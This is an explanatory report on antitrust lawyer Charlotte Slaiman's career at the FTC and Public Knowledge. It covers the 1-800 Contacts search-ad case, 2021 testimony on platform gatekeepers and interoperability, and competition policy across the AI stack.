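# Charlotte Slaiman: antitrust lawyer and competition policy advocate

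## Who is Charlotte Slaiman, and what did they do before Public Knowledge?

Charlotte Slaiman is an American antitrust lawyer and technology policy advocate in Washington, DC. Slaiman has worked for a US senator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Public Knowledge. The FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, and Public Knowledge is a Washington nonprofit that advocates on internet, copyright, telecommunications and platform policy. Slaiman's latest biography, *Charlotte Slaiman* on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes current work on strategy for "an AI transition that actually benefits working people".

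The biographies put these jobs in order but leave out the years. Legal filings and event pages fix some of them:

- Legislative aide to Senator Al Franken: dates unpublished, but before the FTC post.
- Staff attorney at the FTC: in post by 3 November 2016 and still there on 9 February 2018, going by filings that carry Slaiman's name. Start and end dates unpublished.
- Public Knowledge: probably there by 4 October 2018, the date of an event on ITIF's *Charlotte Slaiman*, a page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation that gives the title of policy counsel. Later competition policy director, then vice president.
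- Attorney advisor to FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, meaning a lawyer on the commissioner's personal staff: in post by November 2024, according to the summit speaker page Project Liberty's *Charlotte Slaiman* (2024).
- Strategy work on AI and working people: current, start date unpublished.

### Antitrust law, the FTC and gatekeepers

US antitrust law prohibits monopolisation, agreements that restrain competition, and mergers that lessen it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 covers agreements, and section 2 covers monopolisation. The Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers. Section 5 of the FTC Act, also from 1914, bans "unfair methods of competition", which overlaps with section 1 of the Sherman Act. A firm can break these laws by shutting rivals out or agreeing with them not to compete, but not merely by being large or charging high prices.

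In a merger case, the government usually tries to stop a deal before it closes, so the argument is mostly a forecast of what the combined firm would do. A conduct case is about how a firm behaves, and the lawyers have contracts, emails and prices as evidence. But they still have to show what the market would have looked like without the conduct, which can be very hard.

The FTC has seats for five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They vote on whether to issue a complaint. Staff attorneys, known as complaint counsel, then argue the case before an administrative law judge, who works inside the agency but decides independently. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, who can review the facts and the law afresh. If they rule against the company, it can appeal to a federal appeals court.

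A gatekeeper is a firm that controls other businesses' access to their customers and can set the terms of that access. Google is an example, since an online shop that people cannot find on its search page will lose sales. The term recurs in Slaiman's later work. An article summary on *Charlotte Slaiman*, a ProMarket author page from Slaiman's years as competition policy director, describes Facebook and Google as "digital gatekeepers".

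### From the Senate to the FTC

Slaiman graduated with distinction in government from the University of Virginia and earned a J.D. from New York University School of Law. Neither degree has a published year.

Slaiman worked for Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, on Judiciary Committee issues, including competition, media and consumer privacy. That committee oversees antitrust law in the Senate, so the job was an early introduction to the legislative side of antitrust. The biographies don't mention any particular bill or hearing.

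At the FTC, Slaiman joined the Anticompetitive Practices Division in the Bureau of Competition to investigate and litigate conduct cases. Public Knowledge named only one of them in its later hiring notice, "the 2017 case against 1-800 Contacts for manipulating Google search ad auctions". The case went to trial in 2017, after the commissioners issued the complaint on 8 August 2016.

### How rivals can weaken an auction by staying out of it

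Each time someone searches, the search engine runs an instant auction for the advertising space on the results page. Advertisers bid on keywords, and one shop may bid on another shop's name. The engine ranks the ads by bid and by how useful each is likely to be to the user, and it charges an advertiser only when someone clicks. The winner pays roughly what it needs to stay ahead of the advertiser ranked just below, rather than its own bid, so the price depends on which other advertisers are bidding.

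In this invented example of an ad auction, three shops sell identical boxes of lenses, and a shopper searches for "Alpha". All three ads are equally relevant, and the search engine's minimum price is 10 cents a click.

| Shop | Price of a box | Highest bid per click | Cost per click, open bidding | Cost per click, rivals stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $100 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Beta | $80 | $2.00 | $1.20 | no ad |
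| Gamma | $75 | $1.20 | $0.10 | no ad |

Suppose 60 shoppers click Alpha's ad, 25 click Beta's and 15 click Gamma's. The search engine earns $151.50. If Beta and Gamma agree not to bid on Alpha's name and all 100 shoppers click Alpha's ad instead, the engine earns $10. If ten people who would have bought from Beta now buy from Alpha, they pay $200 more in total for the same lenses. Alpha also has less reason to cut its price, because its ad no longer appears next to an $80 offer.

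How much this matters depends on how many people who search for a shop by name would buy elsewhere if they saw an ad with a lower price. Someone who only wants to reach Alpha's website loses nothing. Much of the litigation was about how many people would switch.

### The 1-800 Contacts case

A contact lens prescription specifies the brand as well as the strength, so every seller fills it with the same product. 1-800 Contacts, a company in Draper, Utah, made about half of all online contact lens sales in the United States in 2015 and charged more than its online rivals. The FTC alleged in its *Complaint* (2016) that the company had recognised as early as 2003 that cheaper sites were taking its sales, and had devised a plan to avoid lowering its prices.

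Between 2004 and 2013, 1-800 Contacts made fourteen agreements with competitors. Thirteen settled disputes in which it had accused a rival of trademark infringement, in most cases because the rival's ads appeared when people searched for "1-800 Contacts". The other was a supply contract with Luxottica, whose chains include LensCrafters. Each side promised not to bid on the other's name. Thirteen of the fourteen agreements also required negative keywords, which tell the search engine not to show an ad when a query contains a certain term. Without them, a shop that had bid only on "contacts" could still appear in a search for "1-800 Contacts" if the search engine judged its ad relevant. The FTC attached a screenshot of a search for "1-800 Contacts cheaper competitors" in which the only ad was for 1-800 Contacts.

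One rival, Lens.com, fought on and won in 2013, when a federal appeals court found too little evidence that its ads confused anyone. Lens.com claimed at least $1.4 million in defence costs, according to *Want to Engage in Anti-Competitive Trademark Bullying* (2021) on Eric Goldman's blog. Such costs may explain why smaller sellers preferred to sign.

The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Motion for Partial Summary Decision* (2016), which Daniel Matheson signed, lists Slaiman among eleven agency lawyers. The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Answering Brief to Respondent's Appeal Brief* (2018) lists Slaiman among thirteen. Slaiman was therefore on the team, but neither list shows who wrote or argued what, so there is no evidence of a leading role.

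The 2016 motion attacked two of the company's defences. 1-800 Contacts had invoked the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, under which asking the government for something, including by filing a genuine lawsuit, does not break antitrust law. It had also argued that nobody had shown its trademark suits to be baseless. The FTC lawyers replied that the case was about private contracts, not the lawsuits that led to them. They argued that a settlement restrains competition because the parties agreed to it, whatever the merits of the suit. The commissioners accepted this in February 2017 and struck out both defences. In his *Initial Decision* (2017), the in-house judge, D. Michael Chappell, remarked pointedly that the Commission had issued the complaint and then removed two defences to it before the trial began.

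Chappell nevertheless ruled for the FTC's lawyers that October, after a hearing with evidence from 43 witnesses. He found that the agreements made it harder for shoppers to find and compare prices, and that some had more likely than not paid more as a result. He also found that the company had assumed trademark infringement without proving it.

The company appealed to the commissioners, who ruled against it on 14 November 2018, by which time Slaiman had probably moved to Public Knowledge. The vote was three to one, with one commissioner not taking part. They disagreed over the "rule of reason", the usual test for agreements between firms. Under this test, the government must first prove actual harm to competition. The company may then argue that the agreement also benefits competition, and the government can respond that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Judges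 don't require detailed proof of harm when the harm is obvious, and the FTC calls such agreements "inherently suspect".

In *Opinion of the Commission*, Chairman Joseph Simons used the shortcut but also set out direct evidence. The economist Susan Athey modelled searches for the company's name without the agreements. In her model, rival ads rose from 0.54 to 1.85 per search, and clicks on them rose by 3.5 per 100 searches. A second economist, David Evans, used different data and estimated that the agreements had blocked 114 million rival ads between January 2010 and June 2015. He estimated that without them, rivals would have had 145,000 more clicks and 12.3 percent more sales. Simons called the results consistent. Both economists found that rivals would have had more ads and clicks without the agreements, but Evans's figures imply about one extra click for every 790 extra ads, a far lower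 rate than Athey's.

The company's own emails supported the claim about auction prices. In 2009, a marketing manager wrote that removing competitors "drives down how much we pay per click". Simons noted that, apart from one old district court ruling, no court had found that bidding on a rival's name infringed its trademark without some other factor, such as a misleading ad. The parties could also have protected their trademarks by requiring each ad to identify its seller clearly.

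In this case the gatekeepers, Google and Bing, were among the injured because they lost auction revenue. That bothered Slaughter, the commissioner whom Slaiman would later advise. She voted with the majority, but in a concurrence quoted in Inside Privacy's *Sights on Online Search Advertising*, she wrote that she would not have supported the case if only search engines had been harmed. She thought the agency should generally use its limited resources to protect consumers, not large companies.

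In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, Phillips argued that the majority had dismissed a real legal dispute. He pointed out that the FTC's lawyers had never called the trademark suits shams. Google itself had barred advertisers from bidding on other firms' trademarks until 2004. In 2009 an appeals court held that selling a trademark as a keyword could count as a "use in commerce", which a trademark owner has to prove, and nine of the thirteen settlements followed within two years. Phillips also stressed how much advertising the agreements still allowed. Rivals could advertise low prices on television or in response to a search for "cheap contacts", and according to the company's expert, most people who typed its name were trying to reach its website. 1-800 Contacts (2018) relied on this dissent in the statement it released the same day.

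The company then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, and won. The judges agreed with the FTC that trademark settlements are not immune from antitrust law, but they rejected almost everything else. The court's opinion of 11 June 2021, available in Justia's *1-800-Contacts, Inc. v. Federal Trade Comission* (2021), does not list Slaiman among the FTC's counsel.

They held that the shortcut was wrong, because courts had too little experience with this kind of agreement and because protecting trademarks could plausibly help competition. They also found it unclear whether the agreements amounted to bid rigging, as the FTC had argued, since rivals could still bid on every other term. Under the full rule of reason, they found the FTC's evidence on prices insufficient. The agency had shown that 1-800 Contacts charged more than its rivals, but had not studied whether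 the agreements raised lens prices. Lower costs per click for one company did not prove harm to search engines across the market.

The FTC might have lost even with a better price study. The court left open whether a loss of truthful advertising is itself a harm to competition, and ruled on the trademark defence. Under its precedent from a 1997 dispute between the makers of Pine-Sol and Lysol, judges should presume that trademark settlements help competition and give weight to the terms the parties chose, even where the underlying claim is weak. The court rejected the FTC's alternative, clear labelling of each ad, because the agency had not considered how private companies would enforce it or how burdensome that would be. It threw out the FTC's order and told the agency to dismiss its complaint.

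A post on Eric Goldman's blog criticized the court for treating such settlements as virtually immune from antitrust scrutiny, regardless of what it said about immunity. The criticism has merit because the court deferred so heavily to the parties' own bargain. The judges did say they were concerned about the negative keywords, which blocked ads even when a rival had never bid on the company's name. But the FTC had not asked them to consider that part of the agreements separately, so they did not rule on it.

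## What did Slaiman do and argue at Public Knowledge?

Slaiman was a policy counsel at Public Knowledge by early October 2018 and later a senior policy counsel. The promotion dates are unpublished, but Slaiman was competition policy director by February 2021, when Public Knowledge used that title in announcing Slaiman's testimony to a House subcommittee. Slaiman (2023), in *Trends in Vertical Merger Enforcement*, still used the title on 19 July 2023. The promotion to vice president therefore came between then and November 2024, by which time Slaiman was back at the FTC.

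Much of Slaiman's job at Public Knowledge was persuading Congress to write new law, whereas at the FTC Slaiman had worked on proving that particular contracts broke existing law. At two hearings in 2021, Slaiman set out what the new law should contain. Google, one of the companies it would have bound, also funded Public Knowledge. When Dan Bishop, a Republican congressman, asked at the first hearing whether Public Knowledge had taken money from Google, Slaiman said that it had, and nobody asked how much. Slaiman was calling for tighter rules on Google at the time, so the money had evidently not bought agreement on regulation.

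### Why gatekeepers are hard to displace

The first hearing took place on 25 February 2021, and its transcript is the House Judiciary Committee's *Reviving Competition, Part 1* (2022). Slaiman told the subcommittee that a gatekeeper can use its power to charge businesses high prices, demand their data, or hold back a business that might one day compete with it.

Network effects also protect the incumbent. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so a newcomer needs users to attract more. People may stay with the old network even if they think the new one is better. Slaiman blamed policy for this, arguing that Congress had chosen not to intervene and could change course.

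Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, was less sure that dominance lasts. He recalled companies complaining to Congress some 20 years earlier about Microsoft's Internet Explorer, a browser that hardly anyone used by the time he spoke. Facebook's Steve Satterfield made a similar point at the second hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Big Data, Big Questions*, 2024). He said AOL and MySpace had plenty of user data when Facebook started, but declined anyway.

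These examples show that a dominant company can fall. But Explorer declined in the years after the government sued Microsoft over it, and Facebook overtook MySpace when most people had not yet joined any social network. A newcomer in 2021 had to win people over from a network that their friends, and often their children's schools, already used.

### Why not leave it to the courts?

By the time of the House hearing, federal and state enforcers had sued Google and Facebook. Slaiman welcomed the cases but thought even complete victories would not solve the underlying problem. A court addresses conduct that the plaintiff proves was illegal, and network effects are not illegal.

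Slaiman also complained about how long such cases take. The 1-800 Contacts case was still on appeal at the time of the hearing, four and a half years after the FTC's complaint. Slaiman argued that rules set in advance would save some of that time and let companies know what they had to do.

Case law was also an obstacle, as Public Knowledge (2020) had described in a letter about antitrust reform. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had pulled out of a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. In *Trinko* (2004), a case against Verizon, the court treated that ruling as close to the limit of antitrust liability. According to the letter, an enforcer now has to prove facts almost identical to those at Aspen. A platform that has never given its rivals access is very hard to sue for refusing, because it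 has no earlier arrangement to withdraw from.

Senator Mike Lee, the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee, thought the enforcers were more to blame than the law. He pointed out that under President Obama they had dropped an investigation of Google and let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. Slaiman agreed that the agencies had missed cases they should have brought, but said that in other cases they had correctly judged that the law would not support them.

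At the House hearing, the antitrust lawyer John Thorne asked for more money and faster trials. He had once brought a large antitrust case to trial in 13 months. Tad Lipsky, a former acting head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, wanted Congress to wait for the pending lawsuits. He also warned against comparing "imperfect antitrust to perfect regulation". He said Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 with good intentions and abolished it in 1995, after it had come to suppress innovation and hurt consumers.

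Lipsky's warning matters because Slaiman wanted to leave the hardest decisions to a regulator. She answered that Congress already regulates telephone and cable companies to promote competition. That is true, but it doesn't explain how to keep a new regulator from ending up like the old one.

### Leaving Facebook, with and without interoperability

Slaiman proposed interoperability as a remedy for network effects. She wanted social networks to work like phone networks, where a Verizon customer can call an AT&T customer. Facebook would have to give competitors an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software exchange data with another's. It would also have to warn them before changing important features, so that their products kept working. A regulator would decide which features to include, and Slaiman suggested starting with the friends list and cross-posting.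 Only competitors that met minimum privacy and safety standards could connect.

Slaiman used their own account as an example. They were frustrated with Facebook, but their thousand or so friends there were not going to move with them. Suppose 20 of those friends have already joined a new network with better privacy protection. The table also includes data portability, the right to take one's data to another service.

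| After moving to the new network | No new rules | Portability only | Portability and interoperability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends within reach | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Old photos and posts | Move only if Facebook allows it | Move with the user | Move with the user |
| A parents' group on Facebook | Out of reach | Out of reach | Depends on the regulator |

Without interoperability, Slaiman must either lose touch with 980 people or keep using Facebook as well. Portability does little to solve this, and Slaiman told the Senate that it would not be enough on its own to create competition. With interoperability, one person can leave without persuading anyone else to. Without it, investors may also refuse to fund a better network if they expect its potential users to be stuck elsewhere.

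The last row comes from a question by Democratic congresswoman Mary Gay Scanlon, who asked whether someone who left could stay in touch with a group of school parents. Slaiman said a regulator would have to work out whether groups could be shared. If they couldn't be, many parents might not be able to leave.

All six witnesses, including Lipsky, said that Congress should explore interoperability, but they were much less certain about how to achieve it. Slaiman called it a software problem, simpler than connecting telephone networks, which had required new physical equipment. Thorne, who had worked on telephone competition, was more cautious. He had seen interconnection work, but details mattered a lot, such as telephone companies being able to charge each other for completing calls. In comments on the House's earlier investigation, the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren supported open platforms as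 a goal but called achieving it "far from a simple matter in practice".

Privacy is one reason, because the new network in the example receives posts and messages from 980 people who never chose to deal with it. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users from an app that collected it through Facebook's own API, often from people whose friends had installed the app. Slaiman wanted safeguards written into the law, and in *Big Data, Big Questions* (Slaiman 2021) praised the ACCESS Act, an interoperability bill, because it would have limited how much data companies could collect this way, banned them from commercialising it and let the FTC write privacy rules. Those safeguards would help, but a new network that relies on advertising would get the connections without being able to earn money from the data that came with them.

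Another objection is that shared standards can hold back better ones. A 2021 article in a Competition Policy International journal called compulsory interoperability a "double-edged sword", since consumers sometimes gain when different systems compete. Slaiman partly agreed. They did not want every feature to be interoperable, because they thought products should still differ, and they expected the rules to change with the technology.

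Opening a network could also weaken the incentive to build one. At the Senate hearing, Lee asked whether Congress would next make successful companies share their trade secrets and intellectual property with competitors. Slaiman's proposal was narrower, requiring Facebook to connect with its rivals but not to share its designs. Still, a large network is worth less to its owner if outsiders can reach the people on it. Slaiman seemed comfortable with this, telling the House that interoperability would not destroy the big platforms but would expose them to competition from unexpected places.

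### How a nondiscrimination rule would work

Interoperability helps a shop that depends on Amazon or a website that depends on Google less. For these businesses, Slaiman wanted a nondiscrimination rule, which would bar a gatekeeper from favouring its own products over theirs.

Several sellers may offer the same product on Amazon, but Amazon chooses which of them gets the "Buy Box," the button that most customers click. Many customers never notice that there are other sellers. Google likewise decides which search results appear with pictures and several links, and those results attract more clicks than plain ones.

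Hal Singer, an economist who testified alongside Slaiman, explained how a seller could enforce such a rule. His model was a 1992 law that stops cable companies from favouring their own channels. The seller would have to prove to an administrative law judge that its product was similar to the platform's own, that the platform had treated it worse because it was independent, and that it had suffered real harm as a result. It could then win compensation and an order requiring the platform to stop.

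Singer mainly worried that entrepreneurs would stop inventing things if platforms copied their products and then steered customers to the copies. Slaiman added that discrimination also protects the platform from competitors. A company that wants to challenge Amazon might start by selling through Amazon, then build its own customer base until it no longer needs the platform. If Amazon can bury the company's listings early on, the company never reaches that point. A rule based only on whether shoppers could find a good tripod would not address this harm.

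Thorne thought a general ban on discrimination was too vague. In the antitrust cases he knew, discrimination was a sign that something might be wrong, and the company could still show that it had a good reason. Singer's test also allows for legitimate reasons, so he and Thorne disagreed less than it seemed. Proving discrimination is a harder problem. Eric Gundersen, who ran the mapping company Mapbox, told the hearing that Google's terms of service barred developers from showing Google search results on a competitor's map. Anyone can read a term like that, but a ranking that changes from one search to the next is much harder to check, and Singer admitted that platforms could exploit how much more they know than the judge.

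Morgan Harper of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group, thought this was a reason to break the companies up, because a platform that doesn't sell its own products has no reason to favour them. Slaiman did not mention breakups in the February opening statement, but by September supported a bill that would let enforcers sue to separate a platform from a business that created a conflict of interest.

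### Data as a source of market power

At the Senate hearing on data on 21 September 2021, Slaiman mainly added that data becomes more valuable when a company combines it with other data. Google may know someone's location from their phone, what they watch on YouTube and what they search for. A company with only one of these sources can't predict that person's behaviour as well. Google can also use data on similar people to fill in the gaps.

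Combining products creates another barrier. Google Maps can tell someone when to leave for a meeting because Google also runs their calendar and email. A startup with a better map might therefore have to launch calendar and email services too, and economists regard entering two markets at once as notoriously difficult.

Slaiman claimed that twice as much data is many times more useful to a company, but gave no measurements. Basic statistics suggests the opposite when the added data is of the same kind. The error in a simple estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a company needs four times as much data to halve the error. The claim is more plausible for different kinds of data, since a location and a search query together can reveal something that neither would alone.

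Markham Erickson of Google told the senators that investment and new ideas matter more than the amount of data. Google had spent $27.6 billion on research and development the year before, and companies such as Zoom, Spotify and Pinterest had succeeded without data from established companies. He added that people give much the same information to many services and that competitors can buy it from data brokers. Lee also pointed out that no single company could control all the data a competitor might need.

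Slaiman agreed that good engineers matter, but said that data matters too. None of Erickson's examples had replaced Google in search, where a record of what millions of people click on is especially useful. Slaiman had also prepared for the argument that data goes out of date quickly, so a newcomer could soon catch up. Old data does lose its value, they wrote, but the big platforms receive new data all the time because their users can't easily leave. This is a good answer, but it also means that the advantage comes largely from the locked-in users, which suggests that interoperability would do more than a rule about data alone.

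A gatekeeper can also use access to data against competitors. Slaiman cited the FTC's allegation that Facebook had let other apps connect to its network only if they agreed not to compete with it, and cut off those that grew too threatening.

### Can privacy and competition go together?

Slaiman saw the lack of competition as one reason for poor privacy. If people can't leave Facebook, it has little incentive to treat their data well. But she did not think competition would solve the problem, because rival companies might race to exploit more data. She also wanted a federal privacy law.

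Protecting privacy can conflict with promoting competition. Google had announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, the small files that advertising companies use to follow people from site to site. Under the replacement, Privacy Sandbox, the browser would do the tracking. Slaiman thought that cookies were bad for privacy but that the new system would leave Google as one of the few companies able to track people across the web. Slaiman cited their own March 2020 essay, "Data Protection is About Power, Not Just Privacy". Google dropped the plan to remove cookies in 2024.

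When Lee asked whether consumers were better off if only Google could collect such data, Slaiman said no. She called it a "false choice" because some data should not be tracked at all. This was one of the few points on which she and Lee clearly agreed.

Sheila Colclasure, who worked for the advertising technology company Kinesso, raised a more awkward objection. She argued that any privacy law would in practice be a competition law, and that limits on who can collect data would hand the market to a few companies. Her employer had an obvious interest in this argument, but it is valid. Even if a law banned tracking across websites for everyone, Google would still know what people did on its own services, so a privacy law alone would not remove its advantage. Slaiman replied that one law should bind Google and Facebook as tightly as everyone else, alongside new competition rules.

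### What happened to the bills

Slaiman's written testimony to the Senate supported six bills by name.

| Bill | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| ACCESS Act | Interoperability and data portability |
| American Choice and Innovation Online Act | Nondiscrimination |
| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act | Limits on acquisitions by dominant platforms |
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Power to sue to separate conflicting businesses |
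| Open App Markets Act | Rules for app stores, including a right to use other stores |
| Competition and Antitrust Law Enforcement Reform Act | Tougher rules on mergers and exclusionary conduct in every industry |

The first four bills had already passed the House Judiciary Committee, and Slaiman hoped for Senate versions. Slaiman told the senators that 32 state attorneys general from both parties had endorsed the four bills. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had introduced the Open App Markets Act with Senator Marsha Blackburn, thanked Slaiman at the hearing for Public Knowledge's support. Slaiman's documented part in the campaign is public advocacy, and neither transcript shows that Slaiman drafted a bill.

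Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced a Senate version of the nondiscrimination bill as the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in October 2021. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in January 2022 and the app store bill soon afterwards, but neither got a vote in the full Senate. All six bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. A more modest bill became law in December 2022. It raised the fees companies pay when they report large mergers, to bring in more money for enforcement. Slaiman had told Klobuchar that the agencies needed more funding, but that funding alone would not be enough.

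In March 2023 Klobuchar's subcommittee held another hearing on the platforms, and this time Public Knowledge sent its president. In *Reining in Dominant Platforms*, Lewis (2023) described online competition as a key part of the group's mission. Klobuchar and Grassley reintroduced their bill that June, and it lapsed again in January 2025. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the app store bill in June 2025. None of the six bills had become law by the start of 2026.

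With the bills stalled, Slaiman testified in July 2023 about what enforcers could do under existing law about vertical mergers, in which a company buys a supplier or a customer rather than a direct competitor. Slaiman praised the FTC and the Justice Department for challenging more of these mergers after court rulings and budget cuts had made the agencies cautious for years. In an excerpt that Public Knowledge published, Slaiman described the "monumental gravitational pull" of the largest platforms on startups. Founders and their investors plan to sell to one of these companies because they know it is the more reliable way to make the returns they need.

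## How did Slaiman's competition work come to include AI?

AI first appeared in Slaiman's documented work on 9 April 2021, six weeks after the House hearing on the platforms, when Slaiman joined a panel at Fordham Law School's annual intellectual property conference. The panellists spent most of the hour on digital platforms and turned to AI near the end (Lim, Geradin and colleagues, 2021, *Antitrust*).

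Even then, the subject was AI as a tool for enforcers. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor, ran a Stanford project to help competition agencies use AI to spot cartels, assess mergers and search company documents. Slaiman's one comment on it was a warning that very good software for analysing numbers would make it even easier to neglect harms such as lost innovation. Antitrust courts ask whether conduct harms consumers, and Slaiman thought they had come to rely too much on the harms that are easiest to measure, above all higher prices.

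Slaiman gave the current example of Facebook, which had asked a court to throw out the FTC's case against it, arguing that it could not be monopolising anything because its service was free. William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman who advised the Stanford project, replied that the same tools could help agencies recover what they had learned from old cases about innovation, citing the proposed merger of Cytyc and Digene, which the FTC had sought to block in 2002. Two months after the panel, the FTC lost the 1-800 Contacts case, partly for lack of evidence on prices.

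Slaiman said nothing on the panel about companies that sell AI. ChatGPT was still 19 months away.

### Public Knowledge turns to the AI industry

In June 2023 Public Knowledge (2023) called for a "public option for AI" in comments to a Commerce Department agency. The group's next set of comments, *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, McPherson and colleagues, 2023), responded on 7 July to a request from the White House science office. It listed Slaiman as one of four staff contacts but did not identify who wrote each part. The page on competition fits Slaiman's job and repeats arguments from the 2021 hearings, so Slaiman plausibly contributed to it. Slaiman's part in the pages on copyright, disinformation or AI safety is unknown.

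The competition page is fairly hopeful because a new technology can give newcomers a chance to unseat the incumbents, although Big Tech survived the move to mobile phones, often by buying rivals or partnering with them. Garcia and colleagues worried that a cloud company might refuse to rent computing power to an AI developer, at any price, unless the developer gave it a share of the business. They saw open-source models as a way to avoid this. Pre-training, when a developer first creates a model, takes a huge amount of computing power. A newcomer that starts from a published model can skip that stage and may not need a special relationship with a cloud company.

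That December, Tech Oversight (2023) and ten other groups, including Public Knowledge, wrote to Lael Brainard, President Biden's chief economic adviser. They thought Biden's executive order on AI did too little about competition. Microsoft had taken a stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had taken stakes in Anthropic. Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had also bought 73 AI startups by May 2023. The letter has no individual signatories, and the web page for Public Knowledge's handout *AI and Competition (One-Pager)* gives no date or author, so both are evidence of the group's position rather than Slaiman's.

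Public Knowledge made its fullest argument about AI gatekeepers in a first-person essay, probably "Challenging Big Tech in the Age of AI", a post listed in its *AI Resources* under 27 February 2024. The essay describes the Google search trial as "last year's" and still undecided, so it was written between January and early August 2024. Much of it sounds like Slaiman, but any colleague who had worked on the same bills might have written something similar. Because its authorship is unconfirmed, this report treats it as the group's view.

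The essay is more pessimistic than the comments of the previous July. OpenAI had hoped to remain a nonprofit but needed so much computing power that it partnered with Microsoft. Google was still paying browser and phone makers to make its search engine the default, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had testified that generative AI did not change the fundamentals of the search market. A judge has since found Google's tactics unlawful, but ProMarket described his September 2025 remedies decision as cautious about interfering with the payments.

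Public Knowledge expected "significant consolidation" around the existing gatekeepers even if the government adopted good competition policies, so it wanted direct regulation of harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, whether or not competition worked. It still wanted competition, because even a challenger that never wins can force an incumbent to treat its customers better.

### How power moves through the AI stack

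The AI stack is the set of layers needed to supply an AI product: chips, cloud computing, data, models and applications. Some companies work in nearly all of them. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, holds data from search and YouTube, trains the Gemini models and puts them into Gmail. OpenAI began by building models and rented computing power from other companies. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) analysed the stack layer by layer to find where antimonopoly law could help.

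In this invented example, a cloud company called Nimbus has its own model and app for reviewing contracts. Larch, a rival model developer, rents computing from Nimbus and sells access to its model to Clause, a rival app. Both apps cost users $30 a month.

| Monthly cost per user | Clause, normal rent | Clause, higher rent | Nimbus's own app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8 | $14 | $5 |
| Model | $4 | $4 | $4 |
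| Running the app | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Total | $27 | $33 | $24 |
| Profit or loss | $3 | −$3 | $6 |

Nimbus spends $5 to provide computing, whoever uses it. If it raises the price it charges Larch from $8 to $14 and Larch passes on the increase, Clause starts losing money on every user, while the costs of Nimbus's own app stay the same. Nimbus can drive out a rival app two layers up without dealing with it, and Larch loses a customer as well.

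But Nimbus might not want to. At the normal rent, it earns $3 on every Clause user. If Clause closes, Nimbus earns $6 on each user who switches to its own app and nothing on those who choose an app that runs on another cloud. The squeeze is profitable only if more than half of Clause's users switch to Nimbus's app. And if Larch can rent equally good computing elsewhere for $8, it will leave. So whether a squeeze works depends heavily on how easily a model developer can change clouds, which is harder under a long contract or when chips are scarce.

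An investment can tie the layers together more loosely. According to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, OpenAI got Microsoft's cloud at a fraction of the cost. In return, it committed to spend billions on that cloud and promised Microsoft a share of its future revenue. The deal's effect on competition is hard to judge because it made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft while also paying for the computing OpenAI needed to compete.

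Data can be a bottleneck too. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results so that its models could ground their answers in current information, and Google refused. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* reports an October 2025 test of the consequences, in which only Google's Gemini, out of three chatbots, answered correctly about a major news event from the previous month. One question is weak evidence, especially since ChatGPT and Claude can search the web by other means. But Google's refusal is still an example of a company withholding something it controls in one layer from a rival in another.

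Companies that supply AI models can also have power over the applications built on them, and these gatekeepers may be newcomers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming tool, and also sells access to its models to companies that make competing tools. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* argues for neutrality rules because a model supplier can decide how its competitors use the model, or cut them off.

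### Fair competition rules

Public Knowledge wanted rules to stop AI gatekeepers from using their power in one part of the stack to gain power in another. It hoped to start with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a nondiscrimination bill that Slaiman had spent years promoting.

Such a rule would require Nimbus to rent computing to Larch on the same terms it gives its own model team. But that team doesn't pay rent, so a regulator would have to make Nimbus keep separate accounts and then decide on a fair internal price, taking into account that a large, steady customer is cheaper to serve than a small one.

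Garcia and colleagues saw another use for the rule. People may come to rely on chatbots to recommend products, and a chatbot's owner could steer them to its own. Amazon's Buy Box raises the same concern, but bias in a chatbot would be harder to prove. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so an investigator would have to compare thousands of answers.

Interoperability doesn't apply as well to AI. Slaiman wanted it for social networks because a person who leaves Facebook loses touch with their friends. Switching chatbots doesn't cut people off from their friends, though they may lose saved conversations, which data portability would fix. The greatest obstacle for a new model developer is the cost of computing, which a connection to ChatGPT wouldn't reduce.

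The coalition also asked the White House to explore structural separation, which would stop one company from owning both a cloud and the models that compete on it. Slaiman had supported a bill in 2021 that would have let enforcers sue to impose something similar on platforms. Separation would remove Nimbus's motive to squeeze Larch, and nobody would need to calculate an internal price. It would also give up any savings from designing chips, data centres and models together, which may be large.

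### Utility-style regulation of the cloud

Public Knowledge suggested that "utility-style regulation for cloud infrastructure" might be needed to ensure fair access. A public utility usually has to serve every customer on reasonable terms, and a regulator may control its prices. Public Knowledge didn't say whether its suggestion meant controlling prices or only forbidding discrimination.

Railways are the classic precedent. *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of Standard Oil, which secretly received rebates of up to 50 percent while farmers and small businesses paid the full rate. Among other things, regulation brought standard accounts, which made such favours easier to find. At the 2021 House hearing, Tad Lipsky had drawn the opposite lesson from railway regulation. Both have a point, because the rebates were a reason to regulate and the federal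 commission outlived its usefulness.

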